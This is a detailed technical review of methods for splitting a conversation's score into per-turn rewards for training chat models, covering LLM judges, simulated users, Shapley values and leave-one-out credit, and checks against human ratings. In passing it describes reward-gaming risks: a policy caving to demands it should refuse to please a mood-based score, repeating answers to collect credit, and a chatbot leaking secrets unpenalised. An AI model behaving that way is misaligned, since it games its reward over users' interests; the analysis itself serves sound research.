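*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways for a language model to split a conversation's score across its turns. In its environment, SOTOPIA, two chatbots role-play a situation such as a negotiation, each with a private goal. At the end, GPT-4o scores how far each chatbot achieved its goal, from 0 to 10.

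GPT-4o then reads the whole conversation and gives each utterance a credit $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. With *G* for the goal score, the turn reward is

$$r_t=G\,\alpha_t$$

The credits don't have to sum to one. In the ticket conversation, credits of 0.5, 1 and 0 would turn a score of 9 into rewards of 4.5, 9 and 0, which add up to 13.5. Yu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict rewards computed this way from only the conversation up to the utterance. They then used it to train a seven-billion-parameter chatbot one response at a time. Their full method averages the rewards for reaching the goal with similar rewards for improving the relationship and gaining knowledge.

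They compared this scheme with three simpler ones on 14 difficult scenarios and tested the reward models in two ways. In the first, they used the rewards to further train a chatbot that had only learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. In the second, they left that chatbot unchanged but had it write several candidate replies each time, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the average goal scores.

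| How the score becomes turn rewards | After training on the rewards | Reward model picks the reply |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (imitation only) | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the full score | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| One utterance gets the full score | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Shares that add up to the score | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Independent credits, goal only | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| Independent credits, goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 6.85 |

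In training, independent credits did best and copying the score did worst. Shares that add up to the score were no better than imitation alone, probably because they shrink as a conversation gets longer and one-response training doesn't need rewards that add up. But when the reward model only picked replies, the shares did best and the full method barely beat imitation. If one scheme simply located the valuable utterances more accurately, we would expect it to lead in both tests.

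Training only on the rewards for improving the relationship gave a goal score of 7.24, about the same as training on the goal rewards (7.21). This raises a similar doubt, since the gain may come from GPT-4o's general assessment of reply quality and depend little on which utterances helped to reach the goal.

Human judges saw a smaller advantage for the full method than GPT-4o did. On 28 conversations per method, they gave it an average goal score of 5.89, against 5.80 for the version with goal rewards only. GPT-4o's scores were 7.81 and 7.21. The trained chatbot also wrote about twice as many words per utterance as the imitation chatbot (77 against 37), and language model judges may favour longer replies. Yu and colleagues cite the longer conversations as evidence that the chatbot hadn't collapsed into short, formulaic answers. They also found that it still scored higher than the imitation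 chatbot with four other language models as judges. On a wider set of 90 scenarios, the trained chatbot revealed its secrets more often than the imitation chatbot did, and none of its three rewards penalised this.

### When the model already knows the score

A language model that is shown a conversation's score can find reasons for it in the responses, even when something else caused it. Suppose two users have the ticket conversation word for word, and one rates it 9 while the other, who is tired and late for work, rates it 4. Given the 9, the model may credit the clarifying question as careful, but given the 4, it may mark down the same question as a needless delay. The responses didn't cause the difference between the ratings, but the model will still attribute it to some of them. Such errors partly cancel out across a very large number of conversations, but LLM-GELI's reward model learned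 from only 360.

The CANDOR scale makes this worse. Its midpoint presumably means neutral feelings, so a listener who gives a 45 felt slightly negative, yet the model must distribute 45 points of credit. If the average rating were subtracted first, the credit in below-average conversations would add up to a negative number.

A direct test of whether the model is rationalising the score is to give it the same transcript with a different score. If it then credits different turns, its explanation follows the score and not the conversation. A second test is to leave out the score. If the trained chatbot does just as well, the ratings contributed nothing. The published evaluations of LLM-GELI cover totals, smiles and finished chatbots, none of which would reveal a rationalised split.

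Yu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When GPT-4o assigned credit after reading the conversation only up to each utterance, the trained chatbot's goal score was 6.69, slightly below imitation. When GPT-4o read the whole conversation, the score was 7.81. Seeing what happened next therefore helps, as expected if an utterance's value depends on its consequences. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from what GPT-4o learned from the later conversation and how much from what it inferred from the outcome.

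Yu and colleagues also had four annotators label the utterances in 20 conversations. GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, with an average of 0.71, and the annotators' labels correlated with each other at 0.82 on average. This is good agreement, though the researchers had refined the prompt using earlier human annotations. It also doesn't rule out rationalisation, because people who know how a conversation ended are prone to the same error. Several other language models' labels correlated with each other at more than 0.7, but models with similar training may share mistaken ideas about what persuades people.

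The LLM-GELI researchers acknowledge that small changes to the wording or format of the prompt can change the rewards significantly, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Yu and colleagues found that having the model grade on a ten-point scale instead of a three-point scale lowered the final goal score from 6.74 to 6.44. A company that uses such a method could split each conversation's score across its turns with several differently worded prompts and discard the cases in which the splits disagree. That would reduce the variation between prompts, but it would not reduce errors that all the prompts share.

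### Simulated users who report their mood

With a simulated user, nobody has to infer the reaction to each turn, because the simulator can report it. In *EIBench*, a language model plays a user in an emotional situation, such as someone who is grieving or who is angry about the assistant's mistake. After each reply it updates two numbers between 0 and 100, the user's negative emotion *e* and the user's trust and willingness to engage, *w*. The turn reward is half the fall in the first plus half the rise in the second, divided by 100:

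$$r_t=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e_{t-1}-e_t}{100}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{w_t-w_{t-1}}{100}$$

If a reply lowers the negative emotion from 75 to 60 and raises trust from 16 to 26, its reward is 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.125. The rewards telescope, as they do in RUDDER, so their sum depends only on the user's first and last states. But unlike a prefix value, which predicts the final score, *e* and *w* describe the user's current mood, so an honest admission that upsets the user now but earns trust three turns later gets a negative reward, and the later turns get the credit.

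The final score, between −100 and 100, measures how far the user's last state moved from the starting point towards a good or bad ending that the researchers set for each scenario. In training, each turn gets the usual GRPO credit for the final score, plus 15 times the difference between its own reward and the average turn reward in the conversation. Suppose a conversation has a GRPO credit of +1 and three turns with rewards of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.05. The turns then get credits of 1.75, −0.5 and 1.75, so training discourages the second reply, which upset the user, even though the conversation went well.

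The researchers subtract the average so that the extra credits sum to zero and the conversation's total credit stays the same. The method still differs from training on the final score, because each turn's update uses only that turn's credit. If the policy learns to avoid every reply that briefly upsets the user, it may miss the better endings that some of those replies make possible.

An eight-billion-parameter model averaged −22.4 before training. Training on the final score alone raised its average to −4.9, adding the turn rewards without subtracting the average raised it to +10.0, and the full method raised it to +22.4. With a different language model as the simulator, the trained model scored +16.6, up from −23.7 before training, so most of the gain does not depend on one simulator's preferences.

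These results show that turn-level reactions can help a great deal when they are available, but the setting avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is that a real user's rating can depend on things that never showed in their messages. Here, the simulator produces both the turn-by-turn moods and the state that determines the final score, so the two always agree. The moods and the final score also both describe the user's feelings, so unless the simulator's instructions prevent it, a model could raise its score by giving in to a demand it should refuse.

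The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's updates are inexact. Both simulators favoured their own model. Qwen3-Max came third of 15 when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. To check the rankings, the researchers collected more than 4,000 human judgements of which of two models had handled a scenario better. The human ranking correlated with the Qwen3-Max ranking at 0.82 and with the DeepSeek ranking at 0.70. These judgements compare models over a whole scenario, so they don't test whether the simulator's mood changed at the right turn. The largest disagreement was over two Gemini models, which people ranked first and second but which were mostly in the middle under the simulators. The researchers suggest that annotators responded to phrases such as "let's figure this out together",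 which the simulators may have undervalued.

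## Removing turns to measure their contribution

A more direct way to measure a turn's contribution is to remove it and see how much the conversation's score changes. The methods described so far instead compare recorded conversations with one another, or have a model read the transcript and divide up the score.

This requires a score $v(S)$ for every shortened version of the conversation, where *S* is the set of assistant turns that remain. Suppose the ticket conversation has these scores:

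| Assistant turns kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| (a) only, the question about the ticket type | 2 |
| (b) only, the refund rule | 5 |
| (a) and (b) | 9 |

The question alone doesn't solve the user's problem. The rule alone scores 5 because the user can't tell whether it applies to her ticket. The sign-off (c) never changes the score.

*Leave-one-turn-out* gives each turn the drop in score when we remove only that turn. With *N* for the set of all the assistant's turns, the credit of turn *t* is

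$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{t\})$$

Removing (a) lowers the score from 9 to 5, removing (b) lowers it to 2, and removing the third turn leaves it unchanged, so the credits are 4, 7 and 0. They sum to 11, although the assistant raised the score by only 7 points, from 2 to 9. The question and the answer together raise the score by more than the sum of what each adds alone, and leave-one-turn-out counts that extra gain in the credit for both.

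The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of cooperating players, avoids this double counting. We add the turns to an empty conversation one at a time, record how much each raises the score, and average over all possible orders. Since (c) never matters, only the order of (a) and (b) makes a difference:

| Turn | Gain if (a) joins before (b) | Gain if (b) joins before (a) | Shapley value | Leave-one-turn-out |
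|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (b) | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| (c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Every order starts at the score of the empty conversation and ends at the score of the full one, so Shapley values always sum to the difference. For *n* turns, the general formula is

$$\phi_t=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{t\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{t\})-v(S)\big]$$

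where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the turns in *S* come before *t*. Researchers already use Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, to value training data and to divide credit among cooperating agents, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes.

The difference method also gave 2, 5 and 0 for this conversation, but only by coincidence. Its rewards depend on how often the assistant finds the right rule after asking, while the Shapley values depend on what the rule is worth without the question.

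*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting in software agents. If a task fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each step gets the full blame. Shah tested the Shapley value on an artificial three-step process that failed only if the first two steps both failed. The estimated shares of the blame were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

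### Turns that repeat each other

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to confirm the rule, and the assistant repeats it in a further turn (d). If we remove (b), the score stays at 9 because (d) still gives the answer, so (b) gets no credit. For the same reason, (d) gets no credit either. Leave-one-turn-out therefore gives the question a credit of 4 and each answer a credit of 0, even though removing both answers would lower the score to 2.

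The Shapley value splits the credit, giving about 2.17 to each answer and 2.67 to the question, which again sum to 7. This describes the finished conversation better, but it can be a bad reward. When the assistant wrote (d), the user already had the answer, so repeating it didn't help. In one-response training, a policy that receives 2.17 for repeating an answer and 0 for signing off will learn to repeat itself. Whole-conversation training doesn't create this incentive because the total is 7 either way. The change in prefix value would correctly give the repetition 0, because the expected score was already 9 before it.

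### What takes the place of the removed turn

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes three ways to change a step in an agent's record, each of which measures something different: deleting it, replacing it, or neutralising it.

If we delete the assistant's question from the ticket conversation, the user's reply, "It's an advance single", has no question to answer. If we delete her reply too, the assistant states the rule for advance singles without her having mentioned one, and seems to have guessed correctly. Replacing the question with a neutral placeholder such as "Acknowledged" keeps the speakers alternating, but her next message still doesn't follow from it.

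Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects removing turns because doing so puts the system in a situation unlike any it normally meets. Mahale instead proposes drawing a new response from the unchanged policy. The credit is then based on comparing the recorded response with what the assistant would usually have written, which gives the causal effect that one-response training needs. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) combines this kind of replacement with Shapley values. It replaces actions with those of a chosen baseline policy, which may act at random, and simulates what follows.

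Redrawing a response also can't measure the value of an action the assistant always takes. If the assistant always asks for the ticket type, every new draw is the same question and the measured effect is zero, however much the question matters. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differs from the original, because a zero effect means little if the action never changed. The zero does no harm in training, since the policy has no alternative to move away from, but it misleads an engineer who wants to know which turns users value.

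### Keeping the later turns or simulating new ones

After changing a turn, we can either rescore the transcript with the other turns unchanged or simulate the rest of the conversation from that point and score the result. The first method measures only the turn's *direct effect*, while the second measures its *total effect*, which also includes its influence on later turns.

Mahale uses an artificial agent to show how unrealistic a record can become when one step is changed and the later steps are kept fixed. The agent looks up a value, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and its action matches that value 90% of the time. If we change the value but keep an action that matched the original, the agent would have taken that action only 10% of the time given the new value. If the action matches 99% of the time, this falls to 1%. The edited record therefore becomes less realistic the more closely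 later steps depend on earlier ones, and a good assistant's answers depend heavily on what it has just learned from the user.

Simulating onward has a different problem, which both Shah and Mahale discuss. Mahale's agent also takes two steps that can't affect the outcome, one of them before the lookup. Suppose the lookup succeeded and the run scored 1. If we redraw the first step and simulate onward, the agent performs the lookup again and gets it wrong half the time. The average score falls to 0.5, as it does when we redraw the lookup itself, so the irrelevant step appears just as important.

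The remedy is to simulate what follows the original action as well as what follows the changed one. For each step it tests, *ReplayRCA* (2026) runs five continuations from the changed version and, as a placebo, five from the agent's original action. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) likewise replays the original action at least three times and compares it with four alternatives. In Mahale's example, this gives the irrelevant step an average effect of zero and the lookup an effect of 0.45, because both versions rerun everything that comes later.

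These experiments depend on environments that a computer can restore exactly. *ReplayRCA* checks that it can reproduce every recorded observation exactly before it changes anything. Nobody can restore a user's state of mind this way, so simulating the rest of a conversation requires a model of the user, and that model's accuracy limits the accuracy of the credits.

### How a scorer reacts to an edited transcript

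Users can't rate conversations they never had, so $v(S)$ has to come from a model, such as a reward model trained on real users' ratings or a language model acting as judge. Shah recommends fixed rules over judges where possible because judges add their own noise, but user satisfaction rarely follows a fixed rule.

A model trained on real conversations has seen few or no transcripts with missing turns, so it can misjudge them in several ways. For example, it may give a transcript a lower score because it reads oddly. If removing any turn lowers the score by two points for incoherence, then even the sign-off gets a credit of 2.

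The remaining turns may also reveal what was deleted. Suppose we delete the refund rule but leave the user's reply, "Thanks, that's really clear". A model that has learned to associate thanks with high ratings may still predict an 8, so the refund rule gets a credit of 1 even though it was the most useful turn in the conversation. Deleting the thanks as well would prevent this but would also remove the best evidence of how the user felt.

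A simple check is to replace a turn with a paraphrase that should make no difference. If paraphrases typically move the predicted score by a point, we can't distinguish a credit of half a point from noise. Deleting turns that clearly didn't matter, such as a second goodbye, would show how much the score falls just because a turn is missing.

### Shapley values for negotiating chatbots

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied Shapley values to the SOTOPIA role-plays, for which Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o assign the credit directly. The method works as follows for each recorded dialogue.

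1. It chooses a number of *coalitions*, which are subsets of the chatbot's utterances.
2. For each coalition, it builds a history containing only those utterances and the partner's replies to them.
3. Starting from that history, two chatbots continue the conversation to its end. This happens twice, and each simulated continuation is called a *rollout*.
4. The value of the coalition is the average score of the two finished dialogues. The score gives a weight of 0.5 to reaching the goal, 0.3 to the relationship and 0.2 to gaining knowledge.
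5. A regression turns the coalition values into one credit per utterance.

The researchers then rescaled the credits, trained a reward model to predict them from the conversation so far, and used that model to train a seven-billion-parameter chatbot.

Because the conversation continues after step 2, the empty coalition represents a chatbot that starts the scenario afresh, not a silent assistant. It scores 5.0 in the paper's worked example. The method still creates unnatural histories, because it keeps later utterances when it drops earlier ones. The worked example is a negotiation between Mia, who wants to finish a video game, and Benjamin, who wants help with a speech. Mia's last utterance begins "Great, let's get started then". In the coalition that contains only this utterance, she agrees to a deal that nobody has proposed, and the simulated partner has to respond.

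**The regression.** Exact Shapley values need a score for every subset, and 16 utterances have 65,536 subsets. *KernelSHAP*, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of subsets $S_k$ by minimising

$$\sum_k w_k\Big(v(S_k)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S_k}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S_k|}\,|S_k|\,(n-|S_k|)}$$

The formula in the SAVOIR paper omits $v(\varnothing)$, but the credits in its worked example make sense only if the researchers subtracted it. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, and infinite for the empty and full ones, which forces the credits to sum to the total gain.

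In the ticket conversation, all six partial coalitions have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again 2, 5 and 0. This fit is off by two points for four of the six coalitions. For example, it predicts that the question alone adds 2, but it actually adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore the closest additive approximation, under these weights, to a score that isn't additive.

The sample of edited conversations must also be large enough. *Tokengeist* (2026) used a similar regression, ContextCite, to find which sentences in a conversation led to a later statement. The conversations in one of its datasets had a median of 77 sentences, but the regression was fitted to only 64 edited versions. The data alone could not determine the weights, so they also depended on a penalty that favours few non-zero weights.

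SAVOIR avoids evaluating every subset of a dialogue's *n* utterances by sampling $12n+2$ subsets, or coalitions, up to a limit of 200, so a long dialogue can need 400 rollouts. Feng and colleagues say that a typical dialogue with 16 utterances needs 98 coalitions, but their formula gives 194. The figure of 98 fits eight utterances, so the 16 may include both speakers' turns. For six utterances or fewer, the formula gives more coalitions than there are subsets, and computing the exact values would take less computation.

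The paper reports that labelling the data and training the reward model took about 20 hours on two GPUs for 7,500 dialogues. At 196 rollouts each, that is almost 1.5 million simulated dialogues, or about 20 a second, which seems very fast. Elsewhere the paper gives 7,500 as the number of labelled utterances, which would mean far fewer dialogues and much more time for each. The total gain that the credits must add up to is estimated from only four rollouts per dialogue, two with the full history and two with an empty one.

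Feng and colleagues present the Shapley value's guarantees as a main advantage over asking a language model to assign credit. Most of these guarantees no longer hold after the last step, which rescales the credits in each dialogue so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 10. The table shows this for Mia's four utterances.

| Utterance | Shapley value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| States that she needs to win the game | 0.4 | 0.83 |
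| Offers to help with the speech | 0.8 | 4.17 |
| Makes a more detailed offer | 1.5 | 10.00 |
| Closes the deal | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 15.0 |

The Shapley values sum to 3.0, the difference between the full dialogue's 8.0 and the empty one's 5.0. The rescaled credits sum to 15.0, which doesn't correspond to anything in the dialogue. One-response training doesn't need rewards that add up, so the mismatch alone may do little harm.

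A bigger problem is that the credits are no longer comparable between dialogues. The best utterance in a negotiation gets the same credit whether the negotiation went well or badly. In the ticket conversation, the sign-off contributed nothing and would get 0. An identical sign-off would get 10 in a conversation where the other two responses lowered the score by 3 and by 1, because it was the least harmful turn.

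**The results.** Feng and colleagues report a goal score of 7.18 on the 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, and describe it as 7.5% better than the strongest baseline. Their own table doesn't support that description. The 7.5% is the gain over SOTOPIA-RL, the method of Yu and colleagues, which scored lower than several others:

| Chatbot | Goal score | SAVOIR's advantage |
|---|---|---|
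| SOTOPIA-RL, rerun by the SAVOIR team | 6.68 | 7.5% |
| DSI, the best trained rival in the table | 6.87 | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 3.0% |
| SOTOPIA-RL, as Yu and colleagues reported it | 7.17 | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues reran SOTOPIA-RL with its published code on the same hardware as their own method. That is a reasonable way to compare the two, but the rerun fell well short of the original result, and their method shows no gain over the original. Yu and colleagues also mention AMPO, which reached 7.50 on the difficult scenarios but writes a long stretch of reasoning before each utterance. The SAVOIR table omits AMPO.

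An experiment that removed parts of the method gives some support to the approach. Using each utterance's own rollout value without the Shapley calculation gave 6.89, using Shapley values without rollouts gave 6.96, and using both gave 7.18. The researchers describe the version without rollouts as replacing $v(S)$ with the final outcome of the whole dialogue. This is puzzling, because if that outcome is the same for every coalition, no utterance makes any difference and all the Shapley values are zero. They may have scored the shortened transcripts instead. The differences are also small for this setting, since changing only the three weights in the score moved the result between 6.98 and 7.18.

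In the human evaluation, five expert annotators assessed the 14 difficult scenarios. They rated how strategic the chatbots' responses were on a scale from 1 to 5, and SAVOIR averaged 4.06 against 3.41 for SOTOPIA-RL. When they compared the credit that the two reward models gave to individual utterances, they judged SAVOIR's fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL's fairer in 15.7%, which matches 47 and 11 out of 70 judgements. They also judged SAVOIR better at identifying utterances that prepared for later success, by 62.9% to 15.7%. Agreement between the annotators was moderate (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52).

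The annotators' clear preference is the best evidence for SAVOIR because it concerns the credits themselves. However, annotators were instructed to give top marks to responses with several tactical elements, such as anchoring and framing, which are the qualities the method aims to reward. A split of credit that looks fair to experts also may not match each utterance's effect on the outcome.

### Leave-one-turn-out credit for search agents

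Leave-one-turn-out costs far less when nobody has to simulate anything. Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, used it to train a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to three times. They replaced each search and its results with a marker reading "DELETE" and kept everything else. The scorer was the model being trained. Its score *S* is the average log-probability that it assigns to the tokens of the known correct answer, $y^*$, and the credit of search *t* is

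$$\Delta_t=S(y^*\mid\text{all searches})-S(y^*\mid\text{all searches except }t)$$

They left the model's final answer out of the transcript because it could reveal the correct answer even after they removed the search that found it. The user's thanks in the ticket conversation cause the same problem.

Removing a search from the complete transcript can give it a very different credit from measuring progress as it happens. In one example, a model had to identify the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. A search found a passage about Sam-I-Am, which made the correct answer less likely, so a method that credits each search with the immediate change gave it −1.86. The model later distinguished Sam-I-Am from the story's unnamed character. Removing the passage from the complete transcript made the correct answer less likely, so the search's credit was +1.56.

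Zhu and colleagues then compared each credit with the average for all searches on the same question and added the result, at half weight, to the usual GRPO credit for the final answer. This comparison can change a credit's sign. For example, a search that made no difference gets a positive credit if the other searches did harm. They therefore added a gate that drops any credit whose sign has changed. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven sets of questions.

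| Credit for each search | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in the answer's probability (IGPO) | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Leave-one-turn-out | 28.5 | 32.6 |

The best method that rewarded only the final answer scored 26.3. The full method scored 5.3 points higher than IGPO without the gate, but leave-one-turn-out alone accounts for only 1.2 of those points. Most of the gain came when the researchers added the gate, which helped IGPO much less. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

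Scoring the edited transcripts added only about 4% to the training time. It requires no simulation. Each attempt at a question needs at most four readings, one of the full transcript and one for each removed search, and the researchers ran these together in batches. The method still has the problem with repeated turns. If two searches find the same fact, removing either one changes little, so neither gets much credit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model such interactions, that they haven't established that the credits are causal effects, and that they didn't test how the marker affects the model's reading. The scorer also needs a known correct answer, which a conversation rating doesn't supply.

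### Replaying conversations with one response replaced

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used replacement to measure how much a chat model's earlier responses affect its later ones. They gave five models tasks such as writing code or solving maths problems, with the instructions spread over several user messages. All five did worse than when they got all the instructions at once.

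The researchers first replaced every response before the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final response again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.027. Large gains and losses partly cancelled out in this average. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. In a controlled set of 264 conversations, one "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original length raised it by 0.068, so the effect was not simply due to a shorter transcript.

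In the main experiment, *Turn Surgery*, the researchers replaced one response at a time and had the model rewrite all its later responses to the recorded user messages. They used 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full instructions. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of the replacements improved the final score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of the conversations, and two thirds of those had more than one such response. In 48.4% of the 157 pass-or-fail conversations, replacing a single response turned a failure into a success. The position of a response was a weak predictor of its effect, which is another reason not to give all the credit to the last turn.

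Some of these rescues may be luck. Li and colleagues compared each replay with the original failed run, whereas *ReplayRCA* compares it with replays that keep the original response. They tested about six responses per conversation. If each replay had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, about 47% of conversations with six replays would contain at least one success. The models ran on their most predictable setting, which should make chance successes rarer, but results still varied. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

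The fixed user messages are a more serious limit for anyone who wants to turn such measurements into rewards. Li and colleagues point out that a real user might have reacted differently. In the ticket conversation, replacing the question with "Acknowledged" would leave the user's reply in place, so she would still state her ticket type and the assistant would still find the right rule. The question would get no credit, even though it drew out that information. The same would happen to any clarifying question, so a policy trained on these credits would get no reward for asking one.

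## Checking inferred turn rewards against human judgements

Two redistribution methods can fit the same conversation scores equally well and still give the same turn very different rewards. To see which rewards to trust, a company can have people judge a sample of turns and compare their judgements with the inferred rewards. This takes far fewer labels than training on turn labels. If three judges rate every response in 200 conversations of five responses each, they make 3,000 judgements, while Amazon collected more than 90,000 for Alexa.

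### Choosing the conversations

The sample should consist of whole conversations that were not used in training. Holding out single turns is not enough, because they share text and a score with the other turns of the same conversation, which stay in the training data.

It helps to split the sample into one part for choosing settings and another for the final check. Conversation scores don't work well for choosing settings. Jia and colleagues, who located errors in maths solutions, point out that they could not use their training data to find the best temperature for locating errors, because it had labels only for final answers. They tried 20 temperatures on one of four sets of problems with labelled errors, and chose 1.0. In a second experiment, with a different network and cleaner labels, the best temperature was 0.2.

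With the larger network, the method led its closest rival by about two points on average over the four sets. One of those sets was used for tuning, and without it the lead falls to about one point. The rival was ahead on the two hardest sets.

### What the judges see and rate

Several people should judge each turn. They need to see the conversation up to that point, because a response such as "Yes, you can" can't be judged without the question. Whether they should also see what follows depends on what they are rating.

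Judges rate *quality* by deciding how well the response served the user, given what the assistant knew at the time. They need only the conversation up to and including that response, which is also all that a reward model has when it scores a new response. Judges rate *contribution* by estimating how much the response raised or lowered the final rating, so they also need the rest of the conversation. They shouldn't see the rating itself, because they may then look for reasons to justify it, as a language model can.

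Ratings of a turn's quality and of its contribution to the conversation can differ a good deal. A plain clarifying question may contribute more than its quality suggests, and other turns contribute less. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of conversations that mix text and images in *InterMT*. They found that a model's responses could look plausible and score well individually while the conversation drifted from what the user wanted and left out key steps.

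### How much agreement is possible

Judges disagree with one another, which limits how closely any reward can match them. If the ratings of two judges correlate at *r* on average, the averages of two separate panels of *m* judges should correlate at

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

If the judges' errors are independent, a reward's correlation with one panel's average can be at most about $\sqrt{\rho_m}$. With *r* = 0.4, this ceiling is 0.63 for a single judge, 0.82 for three and 0.88 for five. A reward that correlates at 0.55 with a single judge is therefore close to the ceiling, but one that correlates at 0.55 with the average of five judges could still improve substantially.

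The ceiling set by human agreement depends on who the judges are. In Amazon's check, three annotators' ratings correlated at 0.94, but when Bodigutla and colleagues gave 400 turns to three novices, the correlation was 0.75. Judges must also work separately if we want to measure how noisy each person's judgement is. Chu and colleagues had their outside annotators discuss and revise their ratings until they reached a consensus, which may give better labels, but we learn little about that noise from the agreement they reached.

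Even a panel that agrees perfectly may differ from the users, as outside annotators did in the search study by Chu and colleagues.

### Why a pooled correlation can mislead

Suppose judges rate the three responses in one conversation 4, 5 and 4, and those in another 1, 2 and 1. For three sets of rewards, the table shows the correlation with these ratings across all six turns and the average correlation within each conversation.

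| Rewards | First conversation | Second conversation | Pooled correlation | Correlation within conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation's mean, copied to its turns | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.95 | Undefined |
| Best turn right, conversations equal | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Best turn wrong, conversations right | 5, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.82 | −1 |

Copying the conversation's label to every turn gives a pooled correlation of 0.95 but doesn't show which turn was better. The second set of rewards gives the best turn the highest reward in both conversations but has a correlation of only 0.30, while the third gives the best turn the lowest reward in both and has a correlation of 0.82.

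This happens because about 91% of the variation in the six ratings is between the two conversations. A pooled correlation mostly measures whether the rewards separate good conversations from bad ones, which the conversation score already does. The copied engagement scores of Ghazarian and colleagues are an example from real data.

Computing a rank correlation for each conversation separately and averaging the results shows how well the rewards order turns within a conversation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the turns, so the rewards and the ratings can be on different scales. In short conversations it can take only a few values, so it is useful to also report how often the better turn got the higher reward, among pairs of turns from the same conversation that the judges rated differently. If ties count as half, giving every turn its conversation's score yields exactly 50%.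 The ceiling, set by how well judges agree with each other, should also be computed within conversations, because judges agree more easily about which conversation went badly than about which turn did.

### Baselines and the worst turn

Comparing the inferred rewards with three simple baselines shows whether a method has learned anything useful. The baselines are the conversation's score copied to every turn, the turn's position, and the response's length. Position matters because judges may rate opening questions lower than the answers that follow, and length matters because readers may favour longer answers. If the inferred rewards have a within-conversation correlation of 0.35 with human judgements and word count alone reaches 0.33, the method has added very little.

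A company also needs to know how often the lowest reward falls on the turn that the judges rated worst. In a five-turn conversation, choosing a turn at random is right 20% of the time. If a method is right 40% of the time on 200 conversations, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the method from guessing. The company should leave out conversations in which all the responses were about equally good, because which turn the judges rate worst is then a matter of chance.

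A model's F1 score for finding unsatisfactory responses can hold steady while its correlation with human ratings falls. The best model of Bodigutla and colleagues matched experts' ratings less closely on a new application than on familiar ones, but its F1 score was almost the same (0.79 on the new application and 0.78 on familiar multi-turn conversations). The new application supplied only 200 turns.

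One-response training compares possible responses to the same history, whereas both figures compare responses at different points in a conversation. Suppose the rewards in the ticket conversation are 4, 5 and 0, and we subtract 3 from the reward of every possible second response. The trained policy stays the same, but the refund rule now gets 2 and ranks below the question. The correlation within conversations, high or low, therefore can't prove whether the rewards are good for training. It is worth having judges compare two or more responses to the same history as well.

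### A good fit to scores with the wrong turns

Research on multiple-instance learning shows that a model can predict conversation scores well and still get the turns wrong, so people still need to judge the turns. Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, studied the standard form of multiple-instance learning, which corresponds to the weakest-link assumption that a conversation is bad exactly when it contains a mistake.

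Let *u* be the share of good responses that a model correctly passes and *v* the share of mistakes that it detects. If its errors on different turns are independent, it judges a good conversation of *n* responses correctly with probability $u^n$. For a bad conversation with *n* good responses and *m* mistakes, the probability is

$$1-u^n(1-v)^m$$

because the model gets the conversation wrong only if it passes every response. The table applies one of Vanwinckelen's examples to conversations. Model A passes 70% of good responses and detects 20% of mistakes, while model B passes 20% and detects 90%. Half of the conversations are bad, and one turn in seven is a mistake. In the first collection, good conversations have five responses, and bad ones have one good response and one mistake. In the second, good conversations have a single response, and bad ones have five good responses and one mistake.

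| Model | Turns judged correctly | Conversations judged correctly, first collection | Conversations judged correctly, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 30% | 78% |
| B | 30% | 49% | 60% |

Model A is more accurate on turns in both collections, but a company that checked only accuracy on conversations in the first would choose model B. Model A's accuracy on conversations rises from 30% in the first collection to 78% in the second, although it scores turns in the same way. A reward model that fits the scores of short conversations may fit those of long ones much worse, so it makes sense to report the fit separately by length.

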